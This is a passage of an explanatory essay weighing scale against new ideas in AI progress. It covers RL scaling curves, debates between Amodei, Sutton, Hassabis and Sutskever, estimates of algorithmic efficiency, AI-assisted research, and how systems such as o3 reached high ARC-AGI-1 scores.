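M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, an M of 10,000 hours of chip time and a B of 1. It would score about 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. Each tenfold increase in the middle of the curve adds about 16 points, which looks log-linear, but the last one adds only about 3.

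Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. They also compared training recipes and found that some that looked better with little compute had lower predicted ceilings, which is Sutton's lesson on a small scale. Most of the common adjustments they tried changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling.

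A few changes did raise the ceiling considerably. One was using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If that estimate is right, no amount of further training with the old recipe could have brought this model to 61%. The change would then meet the strict criterion for a new idea, though few people would call it a conceptual breakthrough. The ceiling also depends on the model and its training data, and larger models had higher ceilings. Developers who reach a ceiling in reinforcement learning may therefore be able to raise it by scaling pretraining.

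These curves are weaker evidence than the pretraining laws. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that each curve uses early measurements from a run on a particular starting model to predict the rest of that run, and calls the curves "very far" from the power law for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues also tested their models mainly on problems held back from their training collection. Such a test shows that a model can solve new problems of a familiar kind.

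The effects of training are harder to predict outside the field a model was trained in. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two mid-sized open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. They then fitted curves to the Qwen runs and trained for nearly twice as long. The curves' predictions held for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning.

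Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or only makes it better at choosing among those it already has. On most mathematics tests, training raised the share of problems solved on the first try but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 tries, which suggests that the models became more reliable but less varied. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised first-try success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. In the chess study, the trained model also solved hard puzzles with correct moves that it had almost never played before training. But a rare success may become common without the model learning a new method, so neither result settles the question.

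### Scaling the time spent on an answer

More computation at the time of answering also helps, though with diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the accuracy of two older open models with different limits on reasoning length. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The first doubling of the limit added 8.7 points and the second added 7.3, even though the second allowed twice as many extra tokens.

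Agents that work for hours improve less evenly. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks in which a program could check progress. The average score rose from 38.3 early in the runs to 44.9 at the end, and curves fitted to the early results predicted the later averages with a typical error of 2.3 points. Although the average rose smoothly, the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% to 48% over the same period, so an extra hour of computation helped some models much more than others.

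### Amodei's short list

Amodei's explanation for all of these curves is a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel that clever techniques matter little and that a few inputs explain most progress:

- the amount of computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that keeps working as the system grows
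- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

Predicting the next token is one such goal, and earning a reward for reaching an objective is another. On this view, developers made reasoning models with existing methods, by applying the second goal to a network they already had. They are now widening the training from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks, as they once widened pretraining from stories to the whole web. The precision fix that Khatri and colleagues found also belongs on the list, because it made the calculations more stable.

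Amodei's list is broad enough to make the hypothesis hard to refute. "A training goal that keeps working" covers any new goal that succeeds, and "quality of data" covers much of what researchers would call method. Meta says changes to architecture, training procedure and data let it match an earlier model with less than a tenth of the computation, which makes it harder to argue that technique matters little. Amodei can answer that he had both training goals on his list before anyone had built a reasoning model. That would mean he correctly predicted the move to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

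He has since become more confident about how soon the approach will succeed. In the February interview, he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His main technical doubt concerned work whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the scaling laws would probably be enough. By September, he said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and called on developers to slow down. He has seen results that outsiders haven't, but his company depends on investors who believe in scaling.

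### The limits that fell

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that the public decides every few months that AI is hitting a wall, while AI's abilities keep rising smoothly. The argument is that later models have already done many things critics said language models could not do, so the next claimed limit deserves little trust.

Past progress gives this argument some support. Amodei points out that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. Patel noted in his interview with Sutton that language models had gone from struggling with basic mathematics to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton acknowledged to Patel that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him, because "language seemed different". ARC-AGI was designed to resist scaling, and the leading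 models have now nearly reached the maximum score on all three versions.

But these cases don't all support scaling alone. Larger pretrained models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and models did well only after developers changed how they trained them. A prediction that more pretraining wouldn't be enough would have been right, even though AI eventually did well on the test. The argument from experience is therefore strongest against claims that AI will never do something. It also draws on a biased sample, because the limits that AI overcomes make news and the many that remain don't. For example, language models still need far more text than a person ever reads, as they did in 2019.

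Amodei calls this difference "a genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, because people are born with brains that evolution has shaped, while a model starts from random numbers. Once trained, he says, a model learns well from material supplied with a question, which can now run to a million tokens. If he is right, a developer goes through the inefficient stage only once, and every user gets a model that learns quickly. Patel objects that companies still build separate training exercises for individual office programs, which would be odd if models could learn those programs on the job. Amodei replies that the exercises are meant to give the model enough variety to generalise, as broad web text did for GPT-2.

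### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks that language models are a dead end. He accepts that they use massive computation, but he told Patel that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He argued in the essay that systems built on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to ones that rely less on it.

Sutton objects that language models learn from text, which shows what a person said in some situation, so they learn to say something similar. A squirrel acts, sees what happens and adjusts. It has a goal, so it can tell a good result from a bad one, and it never stops learning. Sutton argues that a language model has no such goal and doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Like Chollet, he thinks no training can cover everything in advance. A new employee, for instance, has to learn the habits of particular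 clients.

This objection is partly about data. Language models can scale only "up to the limits of the Internet", as Sutton put it, while a system that learns from experience produces new data whenever it acts. Reinforcement learning already eases the shortage, because a model generates its own attempts and needs only a problem and a way to check the answer. Khatri and colleagues scaled their training by reusing the same 53,000 or so problems many times. But somebody has to supply the problems and the checks, which is much easier for mathematics than for the novel or the Mars mission.

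Patel's main reply is that imitation prepares a model to learn from experience. A network with random weights would almost never solve a hard problem, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from. A pretrained model succeeds some of the time, and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever worked. The chess results support this, since better pretrained models gained more from the same reinforcement learning. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

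Sutton answers that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and moved to scalable methods later, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge and were beaten by scalable methods. AlphaGo is his best example. It first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned only from self-play and was stronger. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily play millions of games against itself. Office work and scientific research can't be simulated this way, which is the main reason to start by training on text.

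Patel also asked why reinforcement learning couldn't extend the models' success in mathematics to other fields. Sutton replied that mathematics is calculation, while a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience. He added that nothing in today's training methods makes a network generalise well. He thinks networks that do generalise well do so because researchers adjusted them until they did, and that training on something new often damages what a network already knew. The mixed results of Cheng and colleagues outside mathematics fit his complaint about generalisation. Sutton therefore wants new algorithms for generalisation as well as more experience, which puts him closer to Chollet than to most people who quote his essay.

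### The evidence the position needs

To show that known methods are enough, a developer would have to keep the method fixed, add computation and get steady gains on tasks unlike those in training. No published curve quite shows this. Khatri and colleagues tested on problems that resembled their training problems. Meta kept its test tasks out of training but doesn't say how different they were from the training tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested other fields and got inconsistent results, but their models were fairly small and their training was narrow.

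Amodei would expect narrow training to transfer poorly and would broaden it. That may well work, but every field a developer adds to training leaves fewer unfamiliar tasks, so a rising score becomes harder to interpret. A convincing test needs tasks that no developer could have prepared for, which ARC Prize tries to provide with its hidden sets. It also needs a record of what changed from one model to the next, but the companies with the highest scores rarely publish one.

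## The case that scale and ideas cannot be separated

Other researchers think progress needs both scaling and new ideas because each makes the other more useful. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fits this view. Its main idea, convolution, dated from the 1980s, but AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin only because its makers could train it on over a million labelled photographs with two graphics chips. The same chips would have done much less for the hand-designed systems it beat. Nobody can sensibly say what percentage of AlexNet's success came from the idea rather than the hardware.

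Supporters of this view also argue that researchers need a lot of computation to learn which of their ideas are good, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the reverse can happen too. If they are right, a shortage of chips slows research as well as training.

### Hassabis and Sutskever

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should scale current systems as far as possible, because such systems will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs, and he said DeepMind divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation.

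In 2026, after giving this count, he shortened his forecast for AGI. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) noted that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. The number also depends on what counts as a breakthrough, and people disagree even about whether reasoning models qualify.

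Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. A system that passed would be producing major ideas of its own.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected more data, parameters and computation to keep bringing progress, but not leaps like those of the previous decade. He therefore thought the field was returning to research, this time with large computers.

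Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. Chollet similarly argues that skill gained from little practice shows more intelligence.

The two men differ mainly on what should come first. Hassabis would keep enlarging present systems while DeepMind looks for whatever they lack. Sutskever would first look for a better way of learning and then scale it. He argued in the interview that research needs a fair amount of computation but not the largest amount available, since AlexNet used two chips and the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64.

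In July 2026, Sutskever said SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). A deal with the chipmaker Nvidia would give the company about ten times as much computing power. SSI had not released a notable model or paper by then, so outsiders could not judge whether its methods generalise better.

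### Measuring the gains from better methods

Several studies have tried to work out how much of past progress came from more computation and how much from better methods. They usually estimate compute multipliers, Amodei's term for how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that later studies start from. They used published results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year. In their formula, a model being a year newer affects its loss in the same way as more training text or more parameters. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to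 6.3).

This calculation attributes to better methods any progress that size does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left after accounting for other inputs. The remainder may include things other than better methods, such as better data. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, discusses another problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His model falsely assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption might have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

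### A worked example

Suppose that each year developers use four times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these gains have the same effect as using twelve times the computation with the old methods. Fourfold growth in computation is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on it is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

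Because the gains multiply, it would be wrong to compare 4 and 3 directly. Logarithms turn them into numbers of doublings, which add up:

```
computation:  log2(4)  = 2.00 doublings
methods:      log2(3)  = 1.58 doublings
total:        log2(12) = 3.58 doublings

computation's share = 2.00 / 3.58 = 56%
methods' share      = 1.58 / 3.58 = 44%
```

The answer depends heavily on the efficiency estimate, which is very uncertain. In 2026, Ho's best guess was that efficiency, including gains from post-training, was rising tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. With fourfold growth in computation, a tenfold efficiency gain would reduce computation's share to 38%. A twofold gain would raise it to 67%, and a fiftyfold gain would cut it to 26%.

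The calculation also assumes that a better method gives the same advantage at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple formula for an extreme case in which it doesn't:

```
capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T
```

T is the amount of computation and A is the quality of the best available method. A better method helps only if the developer has enough computation to exploit it. Suppose the old method has quality 1, someone invents a method of quality 16 just before year 0, and nobody invents anything afterwards. Computation grows fourfold a year.

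| Year | Computation | Capability | Capability ÷ computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |

Nobody had a new idea in either of the first two years. But an analyst who assumed that capability equals method times computation would read the last column as the quality of methods. That column quadruples in each of those years, as fast as computation, so the analyst would credit methods with half the progress. In year 3 the apparent progress in methods stops, although researchers are no less inventive than before.

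The shares also add up to more than 100%. Capability in year 2 is eight doublings above the start. With the old method it would have reached only 16, so the invention accounts for four of the eight, or 50%. If computation had stayed at 1, capability would have stayed at 1 too, so growth in computation accounts for all eight, or 100%. An analyst can choose a rule that makes the shares total 100%, but each share then depends on the rule.

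### Two ideas that paid off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that something like this happened with language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

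Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference individually. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an earlier design that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better data, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

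The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters respectively. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss fell faster as computation grew, so its advantage kept widening.

Extending these curves to a typical computing budget for 2023 gives an estimated 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch to early transformers. Dividing computation between parameters and text as the Chinchilla researchers recommended multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all other changes together multiplied it by about 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale. For a developer with a very small budget, methods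 may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The budget for 2023 was about 100,000 times the largest that Gundlach and colleagues used for an LSTM, so a small error in the slope of a curve makes a large difference. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues' estimate is also 6.5 times the total found here, and better data or many small improvements that the experiments missed might account for the remainder.

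If the result is roughly right, advocates of scaling can point out that growing budgets produced most of the gain after the ideas had arrived, and advocates of new ideas can reply that the same budgets would have achieved much less without the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on rare new architectures, and that limits on computation could slow progress in methods.

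### Whether finding ideas needs large computers

Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. Ho thinks, for example, that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same training became very important in larger models. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

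The transformer is weaker evidence that scale helps researchers find ideas. Its inventors worked with modest hardware, as Sutskever says, and its advantage over the LSTM shows up even in tiny models. A small laboratory could therefore have found the transformer, but would have struggled to tell how valuable it would become. Reasoning training is better evidence because it needs a capable pretrained model to start from.

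*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If budgets had stopped growing in 2015, researchers might have looked for methods that work well on small computers. We can't tell from the history of language models how many such methods exist, because few people had a reason to look for them.

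### Better data as a third source of progress

In the 2026 newsletter, Ho also questions whether "algorithmic progress" is the right name for these gains. A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks scale-dependent methods explain part of the gain and better training data explains much of the rest. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay for specialised material and train on text written by other models.

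In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published an experiment on this question in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest budget, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in computation, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

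Patel and Han found that data and recipes affected test scores mostly independently, but their gains in computational efficiency overlap. Together, the newest data and recipe multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which made more computation usable but does not show up as efficiency in a small model. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room for more text of mixed quality.

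Better data can be classed as either scale or a new idea. Amodei counts data quality among the inputs to scaling, but a new way of filtering text is a change of method. If better filtering improves a model, the result can support either side, depending on how an analyst classifies the filtering.

Other studies put the yearly gain much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models on a single scale of ability built from many tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each level of ability.

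| Source | Comparison | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new designs, retrained | 2.1× | Long extrapolation from small models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Published models on a combined scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest training run at each level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
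| Patel and Han | Old and new recipes and data, retrained | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65×, for small models only |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can match a level of ability that someone has already reached. They can do this cheaply by training a small model on a larger one's output, but that doesn't help anyone build the first model at that level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about three times a year, but based it on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such matches as independent support for one number.

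All of these studies also contain little about reinforcement learning, because companies publish few figures on how much computation it uses. Epoch AI has separately estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some tests as much as the transformer did. The studies therefore largely miss the change that contributed most to the first large jump in ARC scores.

### AI systems as researchers

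If AI systems can do research, a company with more computing power can run more of these systems and produce more ideas. A bigger budget would then buy new methods as well as larger models, which would be another reason that scale and ideas cannot be separated.

The leading laboratories already use AI heavily in their research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex added code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This increase in activity does not necessarily mean that the ideas are better.

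METR, an independent evaluator, assessed research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. But the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

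The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives a more direct test of whether AI can find better methods. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that almost all the progress since 2024 came from needing fewer calculations rather than running them faster. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs costing more than $10,000, AI agents were better value than people only for budgets of up to $3,000, and possibly not even for those. Stronger models have come out since.

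Sceptics reply that such agents mostly vary known methods, changing a setting or a component, running the experiment and keeping whatever works. But if Patel and Han are right about data, much past progress came from this kind of work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told them that automated researchers could make many of the same improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. The sceptics' objection is stronger for architectures. If most of the gain in efficiency came from the transformer, finding a successor to it may be worth more than testing many competent variations.

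AI has also found original proofs of open mathematical problems, so it can do more than rearrange what people have already published. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but the only sure test of a new architecture may be a training run that needs a great deal. A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers could therefore have far more ideas than it could test. In the worked example, inventing a method of quality 1,000 in year 2 would add nothing until computation grew beyond 16. The economist Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, adds that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

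Ho thinks the need for computation makes runaway progress through AI research less likely, but he doesn't rule it out, because AI researchers might find methods that help at every scale or improve the data instead. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that two well-known forecasters were still far apart. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

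## ARC-AGI-1: whether the 2024 jump came from scale or from a new method

The first version of ARC was a fair test for both sides because its hidden tasks stayed the same for years while AI systems changed. If more pretraining was enough, scores should have risen steadily as language models grew, whereas if a new method was needed, they should have stayed low until someone found one.

### The record from 2020 to 2025

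The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. A competitor known as icecuber won with about 20% on the private tasks, using brute-force program search. The program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a shape or cropping to an object. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. By the end of 2023, the best contest score had reached only 33%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) credits most of the progress in those years to better libraries of operations.

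Several language models scored lower than icecuber's search program. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached about 10% in 2025, but size wasn't the only influence, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 14% in 2024.

| Date | System | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | icecuber, brute-force search | 20% | Private |
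| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Public evaluation |
| 2023 | Best contest entry | 33% | Private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, asked directly | 5% | Semi-private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with program sampling | 43% | Semi-private |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | Semi-private |
| November 2024 | Contest winner, test-time training | 53.5% | Private |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 answers per task | 75.7% | Semi-private |
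| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 answers per task | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | Semi-private |

Many of the tasks could be solved by brute-force search. Between them, the teams that entered in 2020 solved 49% of the private tasks, all using some form of this method. A score of up to about half is therefore weak evidence that a system can adapt to anything new.

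### Sampling thousands of programs

The earliest large gain of 2024 left the language model unchanged. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had the model write programs instead of filling in grids:

1. Greenblatt showed GPT-4o each task as images and as text, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning. He asked it to work out the rule and write a Python program that applied it.
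2. He collected about 5,000 programs per task and ran them on the worked examples.
3. He took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced, and asked for corrections. This gave about 3,000 more programs.
4. He kept the programs that got every example right, ran them on the test input and submitted the three most common answers.

This approach solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, or 48% with the usual two answers per task. A smaller version that used about 2,000 programs per task scored 43% on the semi-private set.

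Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. The correction step had a larger effect, raising the score from 37% to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without it would have taken about 100,000 programs per task. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like this could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, costing millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

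Greenblatt predicted that ARC would be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale", though he credited his own result to scale plus six days of work. He also argued that the result counts against Chollet's view of language models. Nobody would solve an ARC task by testing 6,000 random Python programs. GPT-4o's suggestions must already have been close to the right rule, so the model had learned something from the examples it was given.

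But GPT-4o scored only 5% when asked directly, and someone familiar with the test had designed the search. Chollet had proposed this combination of deep learning and program search years earlier, and Chollet and colleagues count Greenblatt's result as an example of it. They also point out that the combination had not yet clearly beaten the older brute-force approach, which scored 40% on the private set that year.

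### Test-time training

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each task:

1. Before the contest, a team trains a model on a large collection of ARC-like tasks. One public collection has 400,000 of them.
2. When a new task arrives, the team's program turns each worked example into a practice question with a known answer. Three examples are too few, so it makes more by rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping colours. Three pairs in eight orientations give 24 practice pairs, and every swap of colours gives another 24. The rule stays consistent because the input and output change together.
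3. The program trains the model briefly on these pairs.
4. The adjusted model predicts the output for the test input. It usually does this for several rotated or recoloured versions, and the program picks the answer that comes out most consistently.
5. For the next task, the program starts again from the original weights.

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered test-time training on ARC in 2023. Their team, MindsAI, improved from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest but gave up its prize by keeping its code private. A team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%, using a model with 8 billion parameters. According to Chollet and colleagues, no model that predicted grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. They also report that the top entries still used test-time training in 2025, when the contest moved to the second version of the test.

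The budgets also suggest that method mattered more than computation here. Contest entries had 12 hours on a single graphics chip, which cost about $10. A separate leaderboard allowed commercial models and spending of up to $10,000, yet its best score before o3 was 53.6%, almost the same as in the contest. The comparison isn't clean, because the teams used different models and methods. The contest entries also owed part of their success to all the practice tasks.

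### What OpenAI's o3 did

OpenAI's o3 preview scored far higher without a visible program search or any change to its weights during the test. Its two scores came from the same model, which answered each task 6 times in one setting and 1,024 times in the other. Outside analysts think the most common answer counted as the final one.

The extra computation went into more attempts of about the same length, according to token counts that ARC Prize published. The model produced 33.5 million tokens for 600 answers in the cheaper setting and 5.7 billion for 102,400 answers in the more expensive one, or about 56,000 tokens per answer in both. The 172-fold increase, about 7.4 doublings, raised the score by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. The model already had most of its lead over GPT-4o with six answers per task.

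Chollet thought o3 used a new mechanism. In his view, solving an unfamiliar task requires combining a model's stored patterns in a new way. He guessed that o3 found such combinations by searching through possible chains of thought while a second model scored them, much as AlphaZero searches through possible moves in Go.

Nathan Lambert disagreed in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). He saw no evidence of such a search and thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up o1's architecture and training, probably with a larger pretrained model. One long chain of thought could plausibly run to about 56,000 tokens, so repeated answers and a vote could explain the cost of the test.

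Later evidence favours Lambert on how o3 works. OpenAI (2025) reported that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that it had increased both training computation and the reasoning done when answering by another factor of ten. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 by simple guessing and checking, with no tree search and no second model to judge each step. Chollet's guess about the search was therefore probably wrong. His broader claim, that o3 could build a solution to a new task where earlier models could not, doesn't depend on that guess.

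### New method or more scale

The best evidence that o3 needed a new method is that years of enlarging pretrained models had raised scores by only about ten points. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest base models, which don't reason at length before answering, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models had nearly solved it by then. Vahdati and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% and Gemini 3 Deep Think above 96%.

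But the new method barely raised scores at first. DeepSeek's R1 scored 15.8% and OpenAI's o1-preview 18%, only slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. According to figures from Mike Knoop that Lambert quotes, o1 then reached 32% at its highest setting and about 50% in its "pro" version. The o3 preview, which scored 87.5%, came only three months after o1-preview. Unless OpenAI made other changes that it hasn't described, most of the gain from 18% to 87.5% came from applying more computation to the same method.

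So the new method was probably necessary, and scaling it produced most of the gain. The transformer has a similar history if Gundlach and colleagues are right that its advantage over older designs grew with computation.

The jump may also have come from training on ARC itself. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. In April 2025 OpenAI released a different o3 that it had not trained directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

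The fall from 75.7% to 53% doesn't isolate the effect of training on ARC, because OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and given it less computation per answer. At the medium setting, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. Even so, it scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. Training on ARC tasks therefore can't explain most of the jump, although the released model had probably seen some of the public tasks online.

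Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, suggested in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that scale may have raised the scores without giving the systems the kind of abstraction that ARC was meant to measure. She had valued ARC because a solver was supposed to need little training, few examples and, ideally, little computation. The successful systems of 2024 trained on many extra tasks, multiplied the examples or generated huge numbers of candidate answers. She called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Sutton's essay.

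### How people score

The best independent figures on human performance come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a New York University study that tested 1,729 online workers across all 800 public tasks. Most participants received five random tasks and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
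| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Vahdati and colleagues' figure of 77% for the average worker on the evaluation tasks is therefore too high. It matches the upper estimate for the easier training tasks. An older figure of 84% came from only 40 training tasks.

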